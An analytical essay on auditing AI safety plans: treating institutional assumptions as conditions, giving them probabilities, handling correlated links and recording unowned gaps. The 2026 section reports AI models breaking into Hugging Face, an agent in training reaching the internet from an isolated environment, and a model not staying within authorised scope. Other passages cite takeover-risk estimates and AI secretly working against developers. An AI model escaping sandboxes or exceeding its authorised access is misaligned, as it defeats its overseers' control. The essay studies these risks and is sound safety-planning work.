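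Even within one plan, the ranking can fail if the projects need different amounts of time. Suppose "enough time" in Plan 1 means at least five years, which has a probability of 0.5. The project that adds 0.10 takes two years. A slower project adds 0.15 but takes ten years, and the chance of having ten years is 0.2. If time runs out after five years but before ten, the plan goes ahead without the slower project's result.

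An auditor who assumes "enough time" without giving a number will rank the slow project first, by 0.15 to 0.10. But the other two non-research links hold with a probability of 0.4, so the fast project is worth 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.020 and the slow one 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.012. Stating the number of years in the assumption would reveal the slow project's main disadvantage, because the slow project adds nothing under an assumption of five years.

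AI 2040 shows how much can depend on this assumption. In its scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 with the agreement and would have arrived in 2030 without it. Astral Codex Ten describes a best case in which researchers use the extra years to replace today's AI systems with more mathematical ones whose safety they can prove. If that research took until 2036, an agreement could make the difference between it being worthless and extremely valuable. Research on monitoring today's models would probably look less valuable if we assumed an agreement, though it could be ready before 2030.

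### What a safety case may conclude

A safety case with assumptions can reach a valid conclusion, but only that the system is safe enough if those assumptions are true. Conditional claims of some kind are already normal practice. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies that had appeared by August 2025 and found that AI safety cases most often make conditional claims and support them with test results and similar evidence, often because nobody can directly establish how safe a system is in real use.

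This finding gives only limited support to assumptions about institutions. Lee and colleagues give no count for it, and their classification lists more studies that assert safety outright than studies that restrict it to stated operating conditions, though many studies appear under both headings. The conditions they describe are mostly limits on how people use a system. In one of their examples, a system is safe when it handles only text from internal sources and only authorised employees use it. The system's owner can enforce those limits, but nobody who writes a safety case can enforce a treaty or make a rival company slow down, so an assumption about either needs more outside checking.

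The example is still a good model for wording because the condition is part of the claim. Anyone who copies the sentence into a press release has to include the condition or deliberately cut it. If the assumptions are listed separately at the back of a long document, someone summarizing it can easily omit them without meaning to mislead. Axios' *First look* (2026) shows how little space conditions get in a summary. Its sentence on how AI 2040 would delay superintelligence lists slower research, more transparency from AI companies and a wider spread of power, but doesn't mention that the plan needs an agreement with China.

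Lee and colleagues also describe a kind of claim that covers what happens if its own condition fails. Under such a claim, the system is safe while it stays within tested limits, and if it leaves them, it stops, does less or hands over to a person. A safety case could treat institutional assumptions the same way. In the debate example, the company might promise to suspend the agent whenever an outside inspector finds that staff skipped a reset of the datacentre. The safety case would still depend on people, since it would assume that the inspector checks and the company suspends the agent, but a skipped reset would no longer go unnoticed for thirty runs.

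Few safety cases seem to have such arrangements. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring and management decisions after a system was in use. They want every safety case to state which changes would require its writers to check it again. One such change is a supplier's update to an AI model, which can alter a system's behaviour without any decision by the organisation using it.

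### An assumption that nobody tested properly

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a safety argument that relied on an inadequately tested assumption. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a mistaken MCAS activation and correct it with a procedure they already knew.

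The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in a safety recommendation report in September 2019. Boeing had tested the assumption by triggering MCAS while pilots flew a simulator, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS by mistake. This made the test much easier than the real flights, where the failure also shook the control column, as if the aircraft were about to stall, and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to make sense of all this at once, and they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

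Indonesia's transport safety committee, in its final report on the first crash, found that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. It also found that the flight manuals and pilot training gave no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for the crew to respond. The pilots had to make the assumptions true, but they didn't know the system existed. If an auditor names a board or a government as the party that must make a link hold, it is worth asking whether anyone has told that party.

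A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The guidelines assumed a response within about four seconds. A rule to review that assumption after any simulator response slower than four seconds would have prompted a review six years before the first crash. AI safety cases that rely on staff to notice an alert and shut a system down depend on similar assumptions, and testing them with a drill in which staff expect one clear alarm would repeat Boeing's mistake.

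### An assumption that lapsed

An assumption can also be reasonable at first and fail later. Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In January 2026, an auditor could have cited this promise to support Plan 1's assumption that the developer holds back a model that fails its tests. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

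A conditional score from January would still have been true in February, because it gave only the research's chance of success if the developer held back failing models. But it would have been much less useful, because there was less reason to think that the condition held. An auditor who reviewed the assumption after "any new version of the policy" would have rechecked it straight away, while one who reviewed it yearly could have kept using it until January 2027.

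The new policy also connects the assumption about pausing to the one about security. Whether Anthropic would pause now depends partly on whether it is ahead, so an auditor would have to rewrite the first assumption as "the developer has a significant lead and holds back a model that fails its tests". A theft of model weights could remove the lead and, with it, the reason to expect a pause. An auditor who rechecks one assumption should ask which others depend on it, because listing them makes them look independent.

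### Planning for favourable worlds

The most disputed use of assumptions is to plan for a world that the planners consider unlikely. AI Futures Project calls AI 2040 "a recommendation, not a prediction", but also "plausible enough to aim for". In thezvi's summary, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner adopts a bold policy in 2029, which the project hopes will be the agreement with China.

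80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, puts the odds that something like the plan happens at 5–20%. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by a critic, Friedman, reports a range of 3–15% across the authors. Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate, which may account for the difference. Friedman also reports that the team gives an agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The figures Friedman reports imply only about a 2–8% chance that the two countries reach an agreement and keep it in good order for a decade. Even if the plan goes ahead, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at around 15%.

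The authors have several reasons for aiming at it anyway. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control over AI is more likely than not if the current race continues, so a small chance of avoiding the race could be worth a lot of effort. The authors also think China is more likely to agree than it first appears. Astral Codex Ten explains that the Chinese government shares many of America's worries about AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, adds that worse or partial versions of the plan would still help, because verification and transparency are useful on their own.

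Their other reasons concern the value of planning itself. Astral Codex Ten argues that major political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* compares the team's scenario to the plans for the Normandy invasion, which would have been hopeless without them even though events soon diverged from them. The team also found that writing out a full scenario exposed conflicts between proposals that had seemed good separately. An auditor could use such findings even if the agreement never comes.

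The general defence of such planning is called "playing to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who can win only by drawing the ace of spades should play as if it will come, because nothing they do matters if it doesn't. Jeffrey Ladish argued for applying this to AI risk in a 2022 post, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement makes the same argument about politics. The commenter writes that there isn't enough political will today for strict limits on AI research, but that a sudden rise in it is one of the most likely ways for humanity to get lucky, so a plan that works must be ready.

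The same commenter doesn't think AI 2040 is that plan. It would require researchers to publish their methods, and the commenter expects someone to find a much more efficient way of training AI, which would make controls on giant datacentres insufficient. Another participant replied that the plan makes significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms. Whoever is right, the plan depends on dangerous AI still requiring large amounts of computing power as well as on the agreement, and that requirement could disappear even if both governments kept every promise.

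Ladish was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned about this kind of accumulation in *Death with Dignity* (2022). Yudkowsky expected humanity to fail at alignment and wanted people to improve its odds, however slightly, while staying honest about how bad they were. He objected to convenient assumptions because people rarely stop at one. Each assumption makes the imagined world less likely, until the planners are working on problems in a world that is almost certainly not the real one. Five independent assumptions with even odds have about a 3% chance of all being true, although each may have seemed reasonable when the planners added it.

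Unlike someone planning for AI, the card player knows which cards are left and that every other card loses. A funder can't be sure that an agreement with China is the only way to win, and money spent preparing for an agreement can't be spent preparing for a world without one. The argument for playing to an out is therefore good only if the alternatives are nearly hopeless. Kokotajlo comes close to believing they are, but a reader who is more optimistic about the default path has less reason to accept the bet.

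Séb Krier, another critic, objects that scenarios like AI 2040 stack up disputed assumptions about economics, politics and the nature of AI "like a highly leveraged bet" and then recommend drastic measures. The team replies that it has argued for its economic assumptions in detail elsewhere, and that ten more years would leave far more room for trial and error. The second reply is reasonable about the world after an agreement, but it doesn't make an agreement more likely, so it can't answer a reader who doubts that one will be reached.

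Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change on which the policy depends. China and the United States might both fear uncontrolled AI and still find no terms that both would accept. The concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, are the ones the United States is most likely to refuse. Monitoring could show whether a country had broken an agreement, but it wouldn't give either country a reason to stay in it.

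Friedman expects no grand agreement but still calls verification research a sensible investment, along with crisis hotlines and stronger domestic regulators. This is useful to a funder, because the team that hopes for such an agreement wants the same research. An auditor can estimate what each project that depends on a favourable assumption would be worth if the assumption failed, and report that next to the conditional score. Alignment research that takes until 2036 might keep none of its value, but verification research would keep part, because verification devices could support a much narrower agreement than the one in AI 2040.

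The auditor should also split "the United States and China reach an agreement" into the separate assumptions it contains. An American president has to propose it, China has to accept, Congress and the courts must not block it, and both countries have to keep to it for about a decade. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly suggested that the project at least list its political assumptions. The team says it wrote a supplement on the plan's assumptions, partly to separate its predictions from its recommendations.

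Kokotajlo's view of the order has since changed. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its companies first and then invite China to do the same. Regulating American companies would also slow China, he said, because much of its progress builds on American work. The first assumption would then need the cooperation of only one government. An auditor could give it a separate row and an earlier review trigger, such as the end of the new president's first year in office. Before relying on China to act, the auditor would then know whether the United States had regulated its companies.

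## Giving the link a probability

Instead of assuming that a non-research link holds, an auditor can estimate the probability that it will. Multiplying Plan 1's four probabilities gives it a 0.1 chance of success, and the same calculation gives Plan 2 a 0.18 chance. Finding reliable probabilities is much harder than multiplying them.

### How to reach a figure

There appears to be no standard procedure for estimating links of this kind, so the steps here adapt ordinary forecasting practice.

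The auditor first defines an event and a period, in the same checkable form that an assumption needs. The period can matter as much as the event. In early 2026, the forecasting team Sentinel put the chance of an American strike on Iran at 38% by 8 March, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. The claim that there is enough time depends just as much on its date, which for Plan 1 is 1 January 2032.

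The auditor then looks for comparable past cases and counts how often the event happened. For the developer link, these are cases where a company's own tests gave an unwelcome result. The count will probably make companies look more cautious than they are, because a company may announce that it has withheld a product but leaves little for an auditor to find if it quietly releases one after a failed test.

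The list may also be very short. Suppose the auditor finds one good case, in which a developer held back a failing model. If the auditor began with no idea how reliable developers are, and so treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, that case raises the best estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, but the 90% range still runs from 0.22 to 0.97. Five successes out of five would give an estimate of 0.86 and a range from 0.61 to 0.99.

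Some links have almost no precedents, so a wide probability range is appropriate. For example, *Plan A by AI 2040* says alarming events are roughly on track to scare governments into an agreement, but expresses little confidence in that forecast because the situation is so unusual.

Several people should then make their own estimates before they discuss them, because people tend to shift their estimates towards the first number they hear. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried using language models in place of people in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). Their method imitates a Delphi exercise, in which experts estimate separately, read one another's reasoning and revise. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so I would not treat ten models that agree as ten independent opinions.

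The auditor also has to choose how to combine the estimates. Sentinel publishes the geometric mean of its forecasters' figures, with the lowest and highest as the range. A small problem with taking the geometric mean of probabilities is that the results for a link holding and failing may not add up to 1. If three people give a link 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, both results are 0.43. Taking the geometric mean of the odds (1 to 4, 1 to 1 and 4 to 1) avoids this and gives 0.5. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 belongs in the audit next to the 0.5, because readers need to know how much the estimators disagreed.

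Finally, the auditor asks whether the success of one link would change the chance of another. If it would, the estimators should judge the second link assuming the first holds. Forecasters are used to such questions. For example, Sentinel estimated that if the United States struck Iran by the end of June, there was a 78% chance of 30 consecutive days without strikes by 3 November.

### What the 2026 pauses show about time

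AI companies interrupted their own training several times in 2026, and an auditor might take this as evidence that Plan 1's delay will happen.

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

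A second pause came in September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI resumed on 1 October after eleven days, according to the Swiss news report *Nach Hacks* from cash.ch. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the company's testing agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

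These pauses do show that a leading company will sometimes interrupt training when no law requires it. OpenAI did so under commercial pressure. Slow revenue growth had disappointed some of its investors that same week, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, so they show very little about a delay of years. Plan 1 needs about five years, and AI 2040, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it in their introduction to the Kokotajlo interview, needs roughly a decade of slower development. The auditor can't extrapolate from weeks to years, because the damage to a company doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the pause. A company keeps its competitive position if it stops for a fortnight, but would probably lose it altogether after two years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected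 to release a new model soon. The pauses also ended once OpenAI had dealt with particular security problems, whereas a long delay would have to continue without a similar endpoint.

Outsiders can't easily check the reason for a pause either. 刘 reports that some users suspected marketing and others wondered whether labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

Longer interruptions in other fields are better precedents. From October 2014 to December 2017, the American government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Both delays were government decisions and lasted about three years. The auditor must also count proposed delays that never happened. In March 2023 an open letter called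 for laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months, but no leading laboratory did.

The events of 2026 are much more useful for the developer link. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September that this model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back the model is close to the event that Plan 1 needs, and an auditor can count it as one success. But it is only one, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the same year.

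### What work on a non-research link is worth

The best argument for using probabilities is that funders have to compare projects from different plans, as well as work on the non-research links themselves, and conditional scores don't allow either comparison. In the invented example, the ranking of projects from different plans reversed once the non-research links had probabilities.

Suppose a third project would raise the chance that Plan 1's developer holds back a failing model, from 0.5 to 0.75. The project might draft a law or persuade a board to give an independent committee the power to block a release.

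| Project | What it changes | Gain in the plan's overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 research | Research part, from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Plan 2 research | Research part, from 0.3 to 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Plan 1 work on the developer | Developer link, from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.05 |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is more than either research project adds. A conditional score would give this project no value, because it is calculated on the assumption that the developer already holds back failing models. An auditor who always assumed that the non-research links hold could therefore never recommend working on them.

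Work on the developer also makes the research more valuable. With the developer link at 0.75, the Plan 1 research project adds 0.03 instead of 0.02, because somebody is more likely to act on its results. Doing both projects adds 0.08, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains, 0.07.

The 0.05 assumes that the project would raise the link's probability by 0.25. At the same cost, the project would still be the best choice with any increase above 0.15, because that beats the Plan 2 research. But its supporters would need evidence of that effect, and such evidence is scarce for political work.

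The links are worth estimating even if all the numbers are guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public life, answers a similar objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials behind their warnings. It argues that decision-makers often have to use imprecise and contested expert judgements, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. This argument applies well to a funder, who has to spend the money on something and will favour one plan over another whether or not anyone writes the probabilities down.

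### Greenblatt's estimates of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote AI 2040, has estimated how much depends on people outside research. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each requiring less political will than the one before. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the American government secures one to three years, and under Plan C the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D has only a small team inside a company, with limited computing power, and Plan E has almost nobody. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

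These are one researcher's judgements, and one has changed a great deal. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, gives 45% for Plan D and reports that Greenblatt's figure for Plan A has since risen to about 19%. According to the post, the earlier, lower figure applied only to a nearly ideal version of Plan A.

Suppose some political work makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely. This lowers the risk of takeover by 0.38 percentage points under the 2025 figures and by 0.26 under the newer ones. The revision therefore reduces the work's value by about a third, but the work remains valuable.

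Even this calculation probably overstates the value of political work. The estimates compare worlds that differ in more than political will. A world whose governments cooperate for ten years may also have received an unusually clear warning, which would have made AI companies more careful anyway. Some of the gap between 45% and 19% would then come from the warning, and a campaign that produced the same agreement without such a warning would achieve less.

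Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go towards Plans C and D, even though Plan A has a much lower risk. The think-tank head objects that this treats political will as fixed, when people could be trying to change it. If an audit gives an agreement a 5% chance, readers may conclude that nobody should work on it, which could make the agreement less likely.

The objection is fair to a single probability, but the auditor can give two: the chance that the link holds if nobody starts new work on it, and the chance that it holds if a stated project goes ahead. The difference is what the project contributes. In the Plan 1 example, 0.5 and 0.75 are figures of this kind, and by those figures the political work is the best use of resources. Asking for both probabilities therefore lets the auditor treat political will as something that people can change.

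It is harder to say how large the difference should be. The post offers some encouraging signs. Forty members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, and that number has doubled about every five and a half months. One campaigner in Canada assembled a cross-party group of members of parliament and triggered hearings on superintelligence. But the post also cites research on long doorstep conversations, one of the best persuasion methods tested, in which ten minutes of talk shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. An auditor can't tell from this evidence how much a campaign would raise the chance of a law or a treaty. The author also admits to having a stake, since the think tank does this work for a living.

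The growth of interest in Congress gives the auditor a reason to set an early review trigger. If that interest really doubles every five and a half months, an estimate of political will could be badly out of date within a year.

### Links that rise and fall together

So far we have assumed that the links are independent, and dropping that assumption can change the ranking of projects. In Plan 1, the developer link and the time link each have a probability of 0.5. Without independence, the chance that both hold could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The research project adds 0.10 if all the non-research links hold, so its value is 0.10 × 0.8 × the chance that the developer and time links both hold.

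| How the two links are related | Chance that both hold | Value of the Plan 1 research project |
|---|---|---|
| They never hold together | 0 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| Both depend on an agreement | 0.41 | 0.033 |
| They always hold together | 0.5 | 0.040 |

The Plan 2 research project is worth 0.03, which is more than the Plan 1 project in the first two rows and less in the other two, even though the probability of each link is the same in all four rows.

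The third row comes from a simple model of a shared cause. Suppose an international agreement has a probability of 0.5. With an agreement, each link holds with probability 0.9, because governments slow development and also forbid the release of failing models. Without one, each holds with probability 0.1. Each link still has a probability of 0.5 overall, but the chance that both hold is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

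An auditor who can't model the cause can estimate one extra probability, the chance that the developer will hold back a failing model if there is enough time. If that probability is above 0.75, the Plan 1 project is the better choice.

The evidence from 2026 points in both directions. Anthropic's new policy makes a pause more likely when the company has a significant lead, so time and restraint would tend to occur together. But Altman explained OpenAI's August slowdown by saying that models were advancing extremely fast and that the company would act if capabilities outran safety work. In that case, rapid progress, which leaves less time, prompted the restraint. An auditor should therefore be cautious about assuming even the direction of the relationship, and should report the ranking of projects as uncertain if the ranking depends on that direction.

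### Multiplying many links

A longer plan has more probabilities to multiply, and errors in them accumulate. In a 2022 publication, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied probabilities this way to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He judged each premise assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% |
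| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product is very sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives less than 2%.

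Yudkowsky calls a common error in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who divide an event into many stages almost always make it look too unlikely. They forget to revise the probabilities of later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, they hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. His example is an August 2015 article in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown a strength that makes the fifth much easier to survive.

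Defenders of multiplication reply that this objection only warns against doing it badly. Carlsmith's figures, for example, are explicitly conditional on the earlier premises. Multiplying also helps guard against the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story convincing and forget that every part of it has to be true.

Carlsmith multiplied the conditions for a catastrophe, so the fallacy would make the catastrophe look too unlikely. An audit multiplies the conditions for a safety plan's success, so the fallacy would make the plan look too unlikely to succeed. The result depends on how finely the auditor divides the plan. If one auditor divides a plan into five links and gives each a probability of 0.8, the plan has a 33% chance of success. If another divides the same plan into ten links and also gives each 0.8, it has an 11% chance.

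An auditor can partly guard against this by asking the estimators for the plan's overall chance of success before showing them the links. If they say 30% and multiplying the links gives 11%, somebody has to find out why. The estimators may have treated two links as both necessary when either would be enough, or estimated a late link without assuming that the earlier ones had held. Or the multiplication may be right and their first estimate too hopeful.

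### The overall risk in a safety case

The previous treatment allowed a safety case to conclude only that a system is safe if its assumptions are true. With a probability for the assumption, the case can also cover the possibility that it is false:

risk = (risk if the assumption holds × chance that it holds) + (risk if it fails × chance that it fails).

Suppose the risk of serious harm is 1% if the developer keeps to its protocol and 20% if it doesn't, and the writers are 90% confident that it will. The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.029, or 2.9%. If they don't know the risk when the developer breaks its protocol, that risk could be as high as 100%, so they can only say that the overall risk is at most 10.9%.

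About two thirds of the 2.9% comes from the possibility that the assumption fails. Technical research that reduced the 1% to zero would lower the overall risk only to 2%. Raising confidence in the developer from 90% to 95% would instead lower it to 1.95%. If hiring an outside inspector achieved those extra five points, the safety team would do better to hire one than to eliminate every remaining technical fault.

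*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same formula, the law of total probability, to account for the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. In its example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

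*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. One physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40, which is far smaller than the chance that any argument for that figure contains an error. Very low risk figures from model tests deserve the same suspicion when they depend on how a company will behave.

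Ord and colleagues acknowledge that extra uncertainty could, in general, just as easily mean less risk. But an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall, so allowing for error will nearly always raise it. They add that although no argument can rule out its own flaws, a second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps because both would have to fail. In the example above, if a backup would keep the risk at 1% even after the developer broke its protocol, and the backup is also 90% reliable, the chance that both fail is 1% and the overall risk drops to about 1.2%. This works only if the two are independent, and an inspector whom the developer can dismiss might disappear at the same time as the protocol.

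Barrett and colleagues show how quickly confidence falls in a realistic safety case. They examined a small part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, the claim that a company would detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depends on monitors noticing the attack within one day, staff updating the safety case within another five, and the company shutting the model down within one more, so much of the claim is a prediction about how people will behave.

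The fragment and its supporting statements had seven parts that needed a probability. Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative values between 60% and 90%, which multiplied to a confidence of about 17% in the claim. To reach 95%, each part would need about 99.3%, and the fragment was only a small piece of the whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in judgements about the future.

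Barrett and colleagues also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 1. With the illustrative figures, the doubts came to more than 1, so the method gave a confidence of zero. They list independence among the method's assumptions, but the result is a valid lower bound however the parts are related. That makes the method attractive for non-research links, but it is useless when the links are close to even odds. For Plan 1's developer and time links, it gives zero, the bottom of the range found earlier.

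Both methods also produce a lower overall confidence when writers add a claim they had overlooked, even though the addition improves the safety case. Assurance 2.0, the framework that Barrett and colleagues used, allows assessors to correct for this by hand, but the result then depends on their judgement.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, raised a more general objection in 2017. They reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that supporters usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, instead of an experiment or a historical study. They built counterexamples in which the techniques gave implausible answers, and recommended further validation before anyone relied on such calculations to approve a critical system.

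It therefore seems wise to use the figures for comparisons and distrust the totals. Barrett and colleagues found, for instance, that resolving one doubt would raise confidence in their fragment from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving another would raise it only to 0.20. That is a reason to start with the first doubt, even if nobody believes the starting figure of 0.17.

Greenblatt has used probabilities to question whether companies will produce strong safety cases. In January 2025 he considered what it would take to show that a company's total existential risk was very low, perhaps below 0.25%. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of doing this if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. Such a case would require protection against the best hacking operations of the most capable governments. It would also have to rule out that the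 AI was secretly working against its developers, and Greenblatt thought that even unusually favourable evidence might reduce the chance of this only to about 3%. Under the formula, if a failed assumption would bring a 20% risk, the writers need to be almost 99% sure of the assumption to stay under 0.25%, even with no other risk.

He also expected companies to carry on without such a safety case, because the necessary pause could last many years and would ruin a company's competitive position. He thought a more responsible company might be right to continue, since its models could help reduce the dangers from others. On this view, when a plan needs the developer either to produce a strong safety case or to stop, each outcome has a low probability.

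OpenAI now says it requires safety cases, and it has held back a model, so the second half of Greenblatt's prediction may have been somewhat too pessimistic about short delays. But his argument was about much stricter safety cases and much longer pauses, and nothing in 2026 has tested it.

### A limit on credit for future institutions

American regulators faced a similar problem with nuclear waste. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores radioactive waste from nuclear weapons work in a layer of salt about 650 metres underground. Its safety assessment covers 10,000 years, and a major concern is that someone looking for oil or gas will drill into the waste. Guards and fences can prevent that as long as a government maintains them.

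The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on what the site's operator, the Department of Energy, could assume about how long that would be. Under its rules, the department's assessment may not count on guards, fences and other active controls for more than 100 years after the site closes. The EPA may allow some credit for markers, archives and other passive controls for several hundred years if the department shows that they will last and that people will understand them. Even then, the assessment may not assume that they prevent all accidental drilling. The rules also fix the comparable cases by requiring the department to base future drilling rates on drilling in the region over the previous 100 years.

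In its 1996 application, the department claimed that passive controls would reduce accidental drilling by 99% for several centuries. The EPA certified the site in May 1998 but refused to credit this reduction, so the safety argument had to hold without it.

An auditor of an AI safety plan could set similar limits, though with much shorter periods. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, so an audit of a plan that runs to 2032 might give a voluntary promise no credit beyond the company's next policy revision. A safety case could also report the risk with no credit for the institution. In the earlier example, it would show the overall risk of 2.9% alongside the 20% risk that applies if the developer breaks its protocol.

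## Recording the link as a gap nobody owns

An auditor can also report that a plan needs a link and that nobody has accepted responsibility for making it hold. This requires no forecasting. Unlike a conditional score, which assumes the link holds, it shows readers what the plan still needs, and a reader with the power to fill the gap may decide to do so.

The entry records only whether anyone is responsible for the link, not whether the link will hold. In Plan 1, slow technical progress could leave enough time even if no company or government had promised a delay. Conversely, a head of security could accept responsibility for the weights and a thief could still steal them.

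### Checking who owns a link

Nobody seems to have published a method for checking ownership, so the five steps here are only a proposal.

The auditor first states the need as an action that a particular person could agree to perform. Nobody can own "the developer behaves responsibly", because they wouldn't know what they were accepting. A better wording for Plan 1 is "when a model fails an agreed test, someone stops its release and its use inside the company until it passes". The owner needs the power to stop both, which rules out, for example, a safety researcher who can only advise managers.

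Next the auditor looks for an owner, who must be identified by name or post. For the developer link, sources include the company's safety policy, the terms of reference of its board committees, the legal powers of regulators and any voluntary agreements the company has signed. A statement such as "the company is committed to safety" does not identify an owner.

The third step is to ask the supposed owner to confirm. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, shows why. Senior people had often told the author that other groups "already covered" some institution. On inspection, this sometimes meant that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

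An auditor who accepted the word "covered" would have left those institutions off the list of gaps. A short conversation would probably have corrected the mistake. The auditor could ask whether the speaker accepts responsibility for the institution, what they have done there in the past year, whether they have the time and authority to do more, and who would take over if they left. The author doesn't name the institutions, so outsiders can't check the story, but asking takes so little time that even a small risk of false coverage justifies it.

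If a supposed owner doesn't reply, the auditor should enter "unconfirmed" instead of "unowned", because a security team may have good reasons not to discuss its work with strangers.

The fourth step is to record where, when and how the auditor searched, because the method can greatly change the result. The same post reports that CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance, for exact words and found only one that mentioned "takeover". A commenter then had a language model check every submission and found 108 that raised loss of control over AI or something similar. The post's author replied that loss of control isn't the same as existential risk, and that only about nine submissions described the danger in terms such as extinction. If an auditor wrote only that "almost nobody raises this risk", readers couldn't tell whether the count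 was 1, 9 or 108.

Finally, the auditor names who could take responsibility for the link. The candidate needs the power to act, so for the developer link it might be a board committee that can block a release or a regulator that can keep a model off the market. The time link may have no single candidate, in which case the entry has to list the governments that would need to act together. The gap stays unowned until one of the candidates accepts responsibility.

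Confirmed ownership also needs a review trigger, because a responsibility held by one person can easily disappear when that person leaves or the company reorganises.

### Three findings behind one flag

If an auditor uses a single flag for every link that nobody seems to be looking after, the audit hides differences that matter to anyone who wants to help.

| Finding | Example | What would help |
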